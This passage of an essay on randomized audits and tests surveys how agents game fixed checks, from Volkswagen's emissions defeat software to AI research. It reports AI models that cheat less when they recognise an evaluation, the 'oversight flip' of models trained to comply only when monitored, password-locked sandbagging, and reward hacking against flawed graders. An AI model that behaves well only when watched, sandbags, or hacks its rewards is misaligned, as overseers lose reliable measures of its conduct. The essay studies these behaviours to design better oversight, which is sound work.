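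Kissane and colleagues compared their audits with only 25 to 30 real records, and their attempts to make audits of ordinary chat more realistic failed. The results may also go out of date quickly. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from almost zero to near the level of American models.

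### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model that recognizes a test biases the result only if it then behaves differently. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated as the audits became more realistic. They point out that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested, and their audits may never have made it that certain.

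A newer model did respond. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested two Anthropic models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The last two columns apply the bias formula to an overseer who audits 20% of tasks, if the audited tasks had the same effect as that line:

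| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Rate the audits would show | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 53% | 56.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 7% | 28.6% |

The newer model cheated less either way. But someone relying on the audits would conclude that cheating had fallen by almost 90%, when it had only halved. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days on a single task and calls the result tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it find out for itself, so the figures illustrate how large such a bias could get and don't estimate its size in ordinary use.

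Tests can also overstate the violation rate, in which case *m*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *m*<sub>0</sub> in the formula. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations.

Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what it was meant to measure did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. An overseer may therefore need to think as carefully about what a test appears to measure as about whether it looks like a test.

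Training could widen the gap. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) measures what it calls the oversight flip, the rate at which a model follows a policy when monitored minus the rate when unmonitored. If the violations are breaches of that policy, this equals *m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>. A model that has learned a goal that conflicts with the policy can earn the full reward by complying only when it is monitored. An overseer that rewards good results in audits the model can recognize may therefore train it to behave well only in audits.

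OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluations and real use directly. Another overseer could estimate its own gap by reviewing a random sample of finished acts that it did not audit at the time. The agent could not have known about a draw made after it acted, so the violation rate in this sample estimates *m*<sub>0</sub>. Subtracting the rate in the ordinary audits gives *m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>, if the violations left traces that a later reviewer can find.

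## Varying the test so that it cannot be learned

An overseer can't always hide that a test is taking place. A pupil in an exam hall knows about the test, as does a carmaker that delivers a car to a laboratory. But the overseer can still randomize the test's content or conditions, so that preparing for one version is not enough.

Varying a test is meant to keep an agent from learning to do well on the test but not outside it. If the inspector in the shipment example always weighs the goods, an agent can send the full weight in spoiled fruit and pass every time. If the inspector instead picks one of three checks at random (weighing the goods, examining them or reading the paperwork), the spoiled fruit will fail one inspection in three on average.

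Varying the checks can also backfire by making each one too rare to deter cheating, as in Lazear's argument for announcing exam topics. If an overseer that weighs 21% of boxes instead picks one of the three checks at random for each of those boxes, its chance of catching short weight falls to 7%, well below the deterrence threshold. To restore deterrence, it would have to open more than 60% of boxes or run all three checks on each box it opens.

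An overseer can train or test an agent under many different conditions, so that a trick that works in only a few of them fails. It can also change a single condition and see whether the agent's behavior changes as it should. For example, an inspector who suspects a clerk of copying the declared weight instead of reading the scales can put a brick in the box and see whether the reported weight goes up.

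### A fixed cycle in the laboratory

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and help form smog. For decades, regulators measured these emissions in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a speed prescribed for every second of the test. Europe's cycle took about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometers, at a temperature between 20 and 30°C. Every car went through the same cycle, so the results were easy to repeat and compare, but carmakers also knew the exact test conditions in advance.

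Volkswagen exploited the predictability of an emissions test. According to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from California's air regulator, CARB, the company's software detected the official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The test was easy to detect because, for example, the wheels spin on rollers while nobody turns the steering wheel.

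Selecting cars at random had not helped. Each year the EPA already tested a few dozen cars that had gone on sale, some of them picked at random, but it tested them in its own laboratory. Random selection achieves little if all the cars run the same software and that software recognizes the test.

The software fooled the agency for seven years, as Daly and Krisher (2015) reported. In September 2015, Bunker (2015) warned manufacturers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, to expect extra tests under any conditions that might reasonably occur in normal use, but he did not specify the tests. Software that recognizes only the standard cycle would treat an unfamiliar one as ordinary driving and turn down the emissions controls, and the testers would measure higher emissions. One such test can expose every car with the same software, so even rare extra tests are a serious threat to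 a carmaker.

### From the laboratory to the road

A carmaker can design a car to pass a test without any software that detects the test. An engine tuned to run cleanly between 20 and 30°C will pass in the laboratory but may pollute heavily on a winter morning. Europe cut its NOx limit to a fifth between the Euro 1 and Euro 5 standards, but diesels' real-world emissions hardly changed (Ligterink, 2017, *Real-world Vehicle Emissions*).

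The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) compared diesel cars' actual NOx emissions with the legal limits, mostly using portable equipment. Euro 5 cars averaged 4.1 times their limit of 180 milligrams per kilometer, or about 740 milligrams, and Euro 6 cars averaged 4.5 times their limit of 80, or about 360. Emissions therefore halved, but they rose relative to the limit. Only 10% of the Euro 6 cars would have met the limit on the road. In a separate analysis of diesels built before Europe introduced road tests, ICCT found NOx levels that pointed to a prohibited device in at least 77% of tests and vehicle averages.

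The European Commission began preparing a road test before the Volkswagen scandal, according to its research centre, the JRC. Since 2017, new models have had to pass a drive on ordinary roads with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. Traffic, weather and driving style vary between drives, within legal bounds. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on these drives. For a Euro 6 diesel that meant 168 milligrams, less than half the earlier average.

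Trucks had to pass road tests before cars did, so comparing the two suggests what road testing can achieve. Euro 6 diesel cars emitted NOx at twice the rate of modern trucks and buses, according to CleanTechnica's *Euro 6 Diesel Cars Emit NOx At Double Rate Of Modern Trucks* (2017). Official tests of cars were still limited to carefully prepared prototypes in a laboratory, and the ICCT thought this difference in regulation was the most likely explanation for the gap. Trucks also have more room for exhaust-cleaning equipment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of road testing.

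Europe replaced its laboratory cycle for carbon dioxide with a more realistic but still fixed one. Under the old cycle, the gap between official and real-world emissions had grown from less than 10% in 2001 to 42% in 2015, according to *Road Tested*. Under the new one it was about 14%, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. A better fixed test can therefore remove much of the gap without randomness. The ICCT's figures suggested the gap was widening again, which would happen if carmakers were learning the new cycle. The carmakers' association replied that there were too few years of data to show a trend.

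Road tests also leave gaps. DieselNet's *ICCT study analyzes real world NOx performance of Euro VI-D trucks* describes a rule that divides a truck's drive into short stretches and requires only 90% of them to average less than 0.69 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. A truck that emits 0.4 grams in nine tenths of the stretches and 5 grams in the rest would pass, even though its overall average of 0.86 grams is above the limit. The excluded tenth contains most of the driving with a cold engine, when exhaust controls work poorly. Regulators have since lowered the engine temperature at which the evaluation starts from 70°C to 30°C, but the procedure still misses emissions from cold starts.

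### Agents that run past the coin

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when training robots in simulators. A controller trained in one simulation may come to depend on that simulation's exact friction or lighting and fail in a real room. Domain randomization, a technique from the 2010s, varies these details at random during training so that the controller has to work under many different conditions.

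Researchers also began to generate whole environments at random. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game with a practically unlimited supply of levels. The obstacles vary between levels, but the character always starts on the left and has to reach a coin on the far right. When *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin, trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Reaching the end had always earned the same reward as reaching the coin, so training had not taught them to tell the two apart.

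The variation has to separate the shortcut from the real goal, but it need not cover every case. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

How often the revealing cases appear also matters. Suppose each level is worth 1 point, and a share α of levels reveals the difference between the shortcut and the goal. An agent that always takes the shortcut, and earns nothing on those levels, averages

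1 − α

If α is 1%, the agent scores 0.99, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score may never correct it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested this with a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. With randomly drawn mazes, the mouse learned to head for the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In a version with the cheese usually on a dish, 1% was enough. Earlier researchers had prevented the problem in CoinRun with 2%.

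Abdel Sadek and colleagues then replaced the random draw with an adversary, a program that searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese falls short wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary soon fills the training with such mazes. In the corner maze, all the adversarial methods succeeded even when only 1% of the levels in the original supply were revealing. But the adversary has to estimate the best possible score, and in a harder game with keys and chests, training with one adversary that used a rough estimate worked less well than training on random levels.

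### Varied training and reward hacking

Those experiments assumed that the reward was correct even in unusual levels. Language models often train on tasks with flawed automatic graders and may learn reward hacking, earning the reward without doing the intended task. *SpecBench* (2026) measured this on 30 large programming tasks. Tests visible to the models checked features one at a time, while hidden tests combined them. Every model could pass the visible tests on every task, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew with task complexity.

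*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that ask for a rule explaining why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". An ordinary grader checks only whether the answer sorts the trains correctly, so it also accepts a list that names each eastbound train. To expose this shortcut, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and graded the same answer again. A real rule still sorts the trains correctly after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not.

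Several models trained with automatic graders produced such lists, and models without that training never did. GPT-5 mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort but more than 80 in 1,000 puzzles at its highest.

Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, changing only the grader. After about 500 training steps with the ordinary grader, the model's reward was 3.5 points out of 10 higher than it would have been under the renamed check. With the renamed check as the grader, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that a varied check can prevent a hack, though only for one kind of puzzle. The renamed check worked because it varied the grader, which is where the loophole was.

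The evidence for simply training on a wider range of situations is weaker. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic models on situations similar to those in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas. Bad behavior fell on that test but not in separate audits. In another experiment, they added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need to ordinary safety-training conversations. The model then improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

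In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations from twelve fields, such as law and engineering, in which the model was rewarded for traits like truthfulness and caution. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 outside evaluations and hacked rewards less. But a model whose extra conversations were all about health also hacked rewards less on coding tasks, so the behavior that was rewarded may have mattered more than the variety of the training.

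More variety can make matters worse if the added environments have loopholes. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to exploit a flawed reward for code. Its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. Training on three exploitable areas strengthened the effects. Varied environments therefore need many repairs. During the training run described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments, some of which had leaked the answers.

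A developer can look for such flaws before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the grader, which means feeding it many altered answers to see which wrong ones it accepts.

### Noise in a model's weights

Overseers can also perturb the model itself. A sandbagging model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, which might make it look safe enough to release. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) looked for sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Noise should lower the score of a model that is already doing its best. A sandbagging model may improve instead, because the noise may break the mechanism that suppresses its ability before it destroys the ability itself.

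Tice and colleagues increased the noise in small steps and repeated the process with five random patterns. They then divided the best score with noise by the score without it.

| Model and test | Ratio without sandbagging | Ratio with sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
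| Mistral Large, school math | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The first three models were following instructions to do badly. Mistral Large had no such instruction but had read a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. Ratios slightly above 1 are normal even without sandbagging, because the method picks the best of hundreds of noisy runs.

The UK's AI Security Institute later tried the method on models whose sandbagging was harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team trained five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It classified one of the five correctly at first, and two once it could train the models.

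The researchers tested noise only after the game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they did not, and the two sets of ratios overlapped heavily. If both sets follow a bell curve with the reported spread, a cutoff of 1.1 would flag about half of the sandbagged tasks and a fifth of the others. If one task in ten involved sandbagging, about four in five flags would be false alarms. For models that had only been told to do badly, the ratio was typically about 2, so the 2024 result seems to hold mainly for the crudest kind of sandbagging.

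Training worked better than noise. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that test. This training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was an unreliable way to identify sandbaggers. But a developer who only wants to measure a model's capability can use it without determining whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

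### Comparing scores from different tests

Varying a test makes its results harder to compare. If two cars take their road tests on different days, one may get a cleaner result because the weather was better. The carmakers' association defends laboratory tests on similar grounds, saying they exist mainly so that customers can compare cars.

An overseer can keep a fixed test for comparisons and add varied ones to catch cheating, as the EPA did. It can also give every agent the same random test, as long as it draws the test after they have all finished preparing. Or it can average scores over many variants. If luck typically moves a single score by 10 points, it moves the average of 25 independent variants by only 2. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), which studied how AI agents respond to different versions of the same software tools, recommends reporting performance over a small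 set of versions known to be equivalent.

A lower score on an unfamiliar test than on a familiar one doesn't prove cheating, because the unfamiliar test may be harder. To account for this, *OWE-Bench* (2026) also scores a fixed reference solution on both tests. On one building-design task, the AI agents' scores dropped by 0.107 more on the hidden test than those of the best-known designs. About half of that extra drop was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden test.

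An agent may also learn the whole range of variation. This is not a problem if the range covers the real work, since a car that runs cleanly in all weather and traffic will run cleanly in ordinary use. The danger is in what the range leaves out. In the *Action-Space Shaping* experiments, training on varied tools helped with new combinations of familiar changes, but not with new kinds of change. An overseer can therefore keep at least one kind of change out of training and use it only for testing, replacing it once agents have had a chance to learn it.

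Finally, a variant can be so unrealistic that it measures the wrong thing. A regulator learns little about the air in Paris from a car's emissions at full throttle in an arctic storm. Bunker's letter limited the extra tests to conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use, and Helff and colleagues changed only names, which can't make a correct rule wrong. Without such a guarantee, the overseer can first try the variant on an agent known to be competent and honest. If that agent fails, the variant is probably at fault. But an overseer shouldn't discard a condition just because it is rare, since a truck runs with a cold engine for only a small part of the day and can produce much of its pollution in that time.

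## Randomness in rewards and scoring rules

An overseer can keep its checks and tests fixed and randomize what it pays for the results. The most obvious way of doing this has no effect on behavior. Suppose the overseer in the shipment example opens one box in ten, so cheating brings in 5 a shipment on average and honesty brings in nothing. To unsettle the agent, the overseer tosses a coin every evening and adds 20 to the agent's pay or takes 20 away, whatever the agent has done. This is zero-mean noise: random gains and losses that cancel out on average. If an action *a* earns *R*(*a*) on average and the noise is ε, then

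average of [*R*(*a*) + ε] = *R*(*a*) + average of ε = *R*(*a*)

Cheating still earns 5 on average and honesty earns 0. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average payoff, will therefore rank its actions as before, however large the noise is.

Random weights fail for the same reason. If a score adds up speed and condition, and the overseer draws the two weights by lot, the average score is what the agent would get with both weights fixed at their averages. Not knowing the target would have restrained the manager of Bevan and Hood's nail factory only if the manager disliked risk. A program trained to maximize its average reward has no such dislike. (The controller that drew reward tables for a solver and an auditor was using chance to search for tables with better averages.)

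Even an agent that dislikes risk may not respond to noise. In the model used by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a contract is worth

average pay − cost of effort − ½*r* × variance of pay

to the agent, where *r* measures how much the agent dislikes risk. Noise that is the same for every action adds the same variance to each, so the agent's choice does not change. With *r* at 0.01 and a standard deviation of 20, every action is worth 2 less. The overseer would have to pay 2 more a shipment to keep the agent in the job, and would get nothing in return.

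### Two tasks and a coin

Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper also introduced the multitask problem, in which pay for one part of a job draws effort away from the others. Their main example was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill whatever the tests measured, and that a fixed salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract, even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on any task that competes with it for the worker's time. They also suggested putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

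Randomness is another way to keep an agent working on both tasks. Suppose the agent divides one unit of effort between them, and a coin toss at the end decides which task counts.

| How the agent divides its effort | Average if pay is proportional to effort | Average if pay is the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| All on one task | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three quarters and one quarter | 0.5 | 0.68 |
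| Half and half | 0.5 | 0.71 |

If pay is proportional to effort, every way of splitting effort between the tasks earns the same on average, so the coin flip gives the agent no reason to balance its effort. An even split is best when pay grows with the square root of effort, because the first bit of effort on a task then earns more than the last.

The curve can come from the pay rule or from the agent's risk aversion, and the coin toss matters more in the second case. If pay follows a square root and the overseer can measure both tasks, it could pay half the square root for each. Average pay would be the same, so the coin toss would only spare the overseer from measuring one of the tasks. Suppose instead that pay is proportional, but the agent is risk-averse and values an income at its square root. Paying half the rate for each task gives the agent an income of 0.5 however it divides its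 effort, so even a slight preference for one task will lead it to drop the other. With the coin toss, dropping a task means risking an income of zero, so the agent balances its effort between the tasks to insure itself.

### Hiding the weights from an agent who knows more

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when the benefits of this kind of insurance outweigh its drawbacks. In their model, the agent privately knows which of two tasks it finds less burdensome. A unit of effort on the other task is λ times as burdensome. The agent is risk-averse, and the overseer wants both tasks done. Performance is measured with error, and the agent's final pay is always the sum of its measured performance on the two tasks, each multiplied by some rate.

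Under these conditions, no openly stated rates can get every agent to do both tasks. Suppose some clerks find paperwork 10% harder than packing, and others the reverse. A clerk of the first kind will do both only if paperwork pays 10% more. But clerks of the second kind find that contract even more attractive, and will take it and do only paperwork. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help, because at least one kind of clerk prefers the contract meant for the other.

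The opaque alternative is a coin toss between two pay schedules, one that favors packing and one that favors paperwork. In the simplest version, only the drawn task earns anything, at a rate β. A clerk who does some of both will then put more effort into the easier task, by

ln λ / (*r*β)

With λ at 1.1 and β at 1, a clerk whose risk aversion *r* is 4 puts 53% of the effort into the easier task. The share rises to 60% when *r* is 1 and to 90% when *r* is 0.25. When *r* is below 0.2, the clerk does only the easier task, and the coin toss has no benefit.

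This balance has two drawbacks for the overseer. The overseer has to compensate the clerk for the risk of the coin toss, and it loses some protection against measurement errors, because errors in two measures partly cancel out when pay depends equally on both. The table applies Ederer and colleagues' formulas to an overseer who cares three times as much about the neglected task as about the other. Risk aversion is 4 and the error variance is 0.02; both values come from their own comparisons. The figures are the overseer's profit, in arbitrary units, at the best possible pay rates.

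| Extra cost of the harder task | Best open contract | Best coin toss that gets both tasks done | If the overseer knew which task was harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.052 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 100% | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.040 |

In the first row, the coin toss recovers more than half of what the overseer loses by not knowing the agent's preference. Compensation for risk takes about 13% of the value of the work, compared with about 8% if the overseer knew the preference. In the last row, forcing a balance costs so much that the overseer does better by letting each clerk specialize.

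Ederer and colleagues proved that an open contract is better than an opaque one if the overseer knows which task the agent prefers, the agent isn't risk-averse enough to do both tasks under the coin toss, or specialization is worth more than balance. An open contract is also better if the agent has no preference, except in a special case where the two contracts tie. If the overseer values balance enough, an opaque contract is better when the hidden preference is slight, or when the agent is very risk-averse and the measures are accurate. In these extreme cases, the overseer does almost as well as if it knew the preference.

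The overseer's power to commit matters less here than it does for audits. In the main version, the overseer commits before the agent starts work to choosing the schedule with a fair coin. The result is the same if it instead picks the odds while the agent is working. The overseer can even choose the schedule after seeing the results. An agent who has concentrated on packing should then expect the schedule that pays little for packing, so the agent balances its effort even more and bears less risk than in the main version.

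The argument depends heavily on the restriction to simple sums. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the overseer could use any formula, however complicated, some open contract would give the agent the same incentives as the coin toss at a lower cost. They defend the coin toss because people can understand two simple schedules and may respond badly to a complicated one.

They offer no test on real workers, but they cite law schools, which knew the exact weights in the *U.S. News* rankings. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine said it would no longer fully disclose its method. Withholding the weights is cruder than the coin toss, in which the agent knows both schedules and the odds.

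### Accepting some applicants by lottery

A random rule can also discourage gaming by risk-neutral people if it changes their average gain. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies applicants who can alter how they look on paper without becoming better qualified. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are good risks with a high credit rating, and the other half are bad risks with a low one. A loan is worth 1 to any applicant, and making a low rating look high costs 0.5. If the lender accepts only high ratings, every bad risk pays the 0.5 and gets a loan. The lender can't tell the two groups apart, so it is right half the time whatever fixed rule it uses.

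Suppose the lender announces that it will accept every high rating and half of the low ones, chosen at random. An applicant with a low rating already has a 0.5 chance of a loan, so faking would add only 0.5, exactly what it costs. Nobody fakes, and the lender is right about all the good risks and half the bad ones, or 75% of applicants. In general, if faking costs *c*, the lender can accept a share 1 − *c* of low ratings and be right in ½ + *c*/2 of all cases. The lottery works because it narrows the gap between the two ratings in the chance of a loan. If loans came in any size, giving every low-rated applicant half a loan would have the same effect on incentives.

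A fixed rule can sometimes be as accurate as a random one. Suppose applicants have scores from 1 to 100, those with 50 or more are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. A cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because someone with 49 would have to spend the full value of acceptance to reach it. But people with 50 or 51 have to raise their scores even though they are already qualified. Braverman and Garg therefore measured efficiency as accuracy minus what qualified people spend on looking better. For a single feature and fairly general costs, they proved that the greatest efficiency can always be achieved by a rule, usually a random one, that gives nobody a reason to alter that feature.

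Such a rule has the same weakness as an announced audit probability. Once it works, the lender would rather drop it and reject every applicant with a low rating. Braverman and Garg proved that this temptation arises whenever a lottery is more accurate than every fixed rule.

They suggest making the information noisy instead. Suppose the lender sees only an unreliable rating, which is high for every good risk and for half of the bad ones. The lender accepts everyone with a high rating, nobody gains by faking, and it is again right 75% of the time. It has no reason to change the rule, since two thirds of the people with high ratings are good risks. Unlike the evening coin toss, this noise matters because the lender applies a cutoff to the noisy rating, so the noise changes each applicant's chance of a loan. A regulator could do this by limiting what lenders may see, which is easier than making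 them keep a promise to ignore what they know.

### Choosing a rule at random for each applicant

A lender may not know in advance which rule works best. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a learner that handles applicants one at a time, draws a rule at random for each, and later finds out who was qualified. In this setting the learner should reveal the drawn rule before the applicant responds, whereas an inspector should keep the draw hidden. Earlier research had shown that if the learner hides the draw, its extra mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of applicants.

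The likely reason is that applicants who see the rule drawn respond as they would if it were permanent, so the learner's error rate is the average error rate of the rules it draws from. Applicants who know only the odds respond to the mixture, which can perform worse than any rule in it. The draw is still hidden from the adversary, who in this model can choose each applicant knowing only the odds.

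Hutton and colleagues proved that the number of mistakes beyond those of the best candidate rule grows only as

√(*T* log *n*)

for *T* applicants and *n* candidate rules, up to a constant factor. With 100 rules, that is about 215 extra mistakes in 10,000 applicants and 2,150 in a million, so the extra error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. No method can do better even when applicants never game the rules.

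One of their algorithms assumes that some candidate rule is perfect, and most of the time it draws a rule at random from those that have not yet failed. Occasionally, about 2% of the time with 100 rules and 10,000 applicants, it accepts whoever comes. An applicant who is sure to be accepted has no reason to alter anything, so the learner sees the true features and can discard every rule that would have been wrong. Randomizing reduces mistakes over short runs like this, but over long enough runs it can't beat a lower bound on mistakes that researchers had previously proved only for learners that don't randomize.

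The guarantees require the learner to know which features applicants can change and to find out whether each applicant was qualified. A lender usually doesn't learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

### Random prices for honest reports

Random prices can penalize lying about how much one wants something. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) considers a planner that repeatedly gives a resource, such as time on a computer cluster, to one of several agents while keeping to a long-term budget. The planner sets internal prices from past use, so agents can misreport their needs now to lower future prices, even if lying brings no immediate gain.

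The planner's defence is to run an occasional random round. It picks one agent and a price between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and sells the resource at that price if the agent's reported value is at least as high. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the agent reports 0.7. If the price falls between the two, which happens 20% of the time, the agent overpays by 0.1 on average, for an expected loss of 0.02. Reporting 0.3 costs the same 0.02 in missed bargains. For a true value *v* and a report *u*, the expected loss in a random round is

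(*u* − *v*)² / 2

The price itself doesn't depend on the report, so the agent can't improve it by lying.

Random rounds are rare, so the expected penalty for lying in any one round is tiny. The planner makes this penalty enough to deter lying by holding its internal prices fixed for long periods, which delays any benefit from a lie until much later. Suppose there are ten agents, a period lasts 1,000 rounds with one random round on average, and agents value each round 10% less than the one before. Under Dai and colleagues' bounds, a lie of 0.2 could then benefit an agent only in about the last 146 rounds of a period.

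They proved that their mechanism has an equilibrium in which agents report almost truthfully in nearly every round and the planner never exceeds its budget. The total value lost, compared with what a planner who knew everything in advance would achieve, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Some loss of that order is unavoidable even when agents are honest. In their simulations, programs that learned by trial and error misreported heavily under the standard method and reported almost truthfully under the new one. The proof assumes that agents are impatient and that the planner announces the whole mechanism and sticks to it. It doesn't rule out other, less honest equilibria.

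### Secret rules and public lotteries

Organizations that keep their scoring rules secret often say that disclosure would help people game the rules. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) reply that the decision-maker is supposed to act for the public but also has interests of its own. On their view, secrecy lets an overseer avoid oversight, because it can hide bias, carelessness or a rule that harms others to benefit the organization.

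Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions all hold. The rule must rely on imperfect proxies for what it is meant to measure. The disclosure must concern something people can change, and changing it must be worth the effort or expense. The change must also improve their score without making them better qualified. For example, a lender could safely reveal that it considers an applicant's age, because applicants can't change their age.

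Even where secrecy is justified, the lender can publish its error rates without revealing the rule. Cofone and Strandburg want lopsided errors, or large differences between social groups, to create a presumption in favor of further disclosure, which the decision-maker could try to rebut. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants but wrongly accepts only 2% of bad ones. That pattern might mean the lender is putting its own interests ahead of the applicants'. If people really could exploit some details, the lender can disclose those to an auditor instead of the public.

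The accountability objection is much weaker against a disclosed lottery. Ederer and colleagues' agent knows both pay schedules and the odds, Braverman and Garg's lender publishes the chance of acceptance for every rating, and Dai and colleagues' planner announces its entire mechanism. Only the draw has to stay hidden, and in Hutton and colleagues' setting even the draw doesn't have to be. Once people have acted, the overseer can reveal the draw and prove that it was fair. If the rule is secret, outsiders can't check the results against it. If that rule is also fixed, the people it scores may gradually work it out, which leaves a predictable gap that the public can't see.

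A system that uses a lottery can still be secretive. New York City assigns pupils to schools using priority rules and random numbers, but according to Cofone and Strandburg it does not disclose the process to parents. Officials cite trade secrecy and the risk of gaming. Parents can't change a randomly assigned number, so the risk of gaming is a weak reason to hide how the city draws them.

A published lottery can still look like a biased rule. The lender that accepts half of the applicants with low ratings makes all its mistakes in one direction, the kind of pattern that would trigger Cofone and Strandburg's presumption. It could respond by pointing to the announced odds and the record of draws. It would be harder to justify the decision to a rejected applicant whose neighbor had the same rating and got a loan. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical applicants to get identical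 outcomes, in which case the lender couldn't use even a fully open lottery.

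## Forced exploration and the choice between equilibria

An overseer can also partly randomize the agents' own actions. This forced exploration may move a group out of a bad equilibrium or correct a learner's outdated estimate, but it can also move a group out of a good equilibrium or show an honest agent that it can gain by cheating.

Suppose ten agents hand goods over to one another every day, each dealing with all the other nine, and there are two norms for doing it. Norm X is a careful procedure that works only if both sides follow it. Norm Y is older and sloppier. An agent's earnings depend on both sides' choices:

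| | Partner follows X | Partner follows Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows X | 4 | 0 |
| Agent follows Y | 2 | 3 |

If a share *s* of an agent's partners follow X, the agent earns 4*s* on average by following X and 2*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − *s* by following Y. Following X therefore earns more only when *s* is above 0.6. Both norms are equilibria. Everyone would earn more if all followed X, but an agent that switched to X while everyone else followed Y would earn nothing.

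### Rare mistakes favor the worse norm

Suppose each agent has a small chance of deviating each day, and otherwise gives the best reply to what the others did the day before. If only one or two deviate, they soon return to the norm. The group can switch norms when six agents follow X and four follow Y. A Y-follower then sees six of the other nine following X, which is enough to make it switch, while an X-follower sees only five and has reason to switch to Y. Reaching this split takes six simultaneous deviations if everyone starts at Y, but only four if everyone starts at X.

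The table gives the average waits if the group always crosses over once it reaches the tipping point:

| Daily chance that each agent deviates | Average wait to leave X | Average wait to leave Y | Share of time spent at Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 days | 19 years | 98.9% |
| 5% | 2.7 years | 1,000 years | 99.7% |
| 1% | 1,400 years | 13 million years | 99.99% |

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob worked out the general theory in 1993, as did Peyton Young in a separate paper. As random deviations become rarer, the group spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium they are least likely to disrupt. Economists call this equilibrium stochastically stable. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), Young's theory predicts that in games like this one it will be the risk-dominant equilibrium, whose action is the better reply when the other side is equally likely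 to choose either action. At even odds Y earns 2.5 and X earns 2, so random deviations favor Y even though everyone prefers X.

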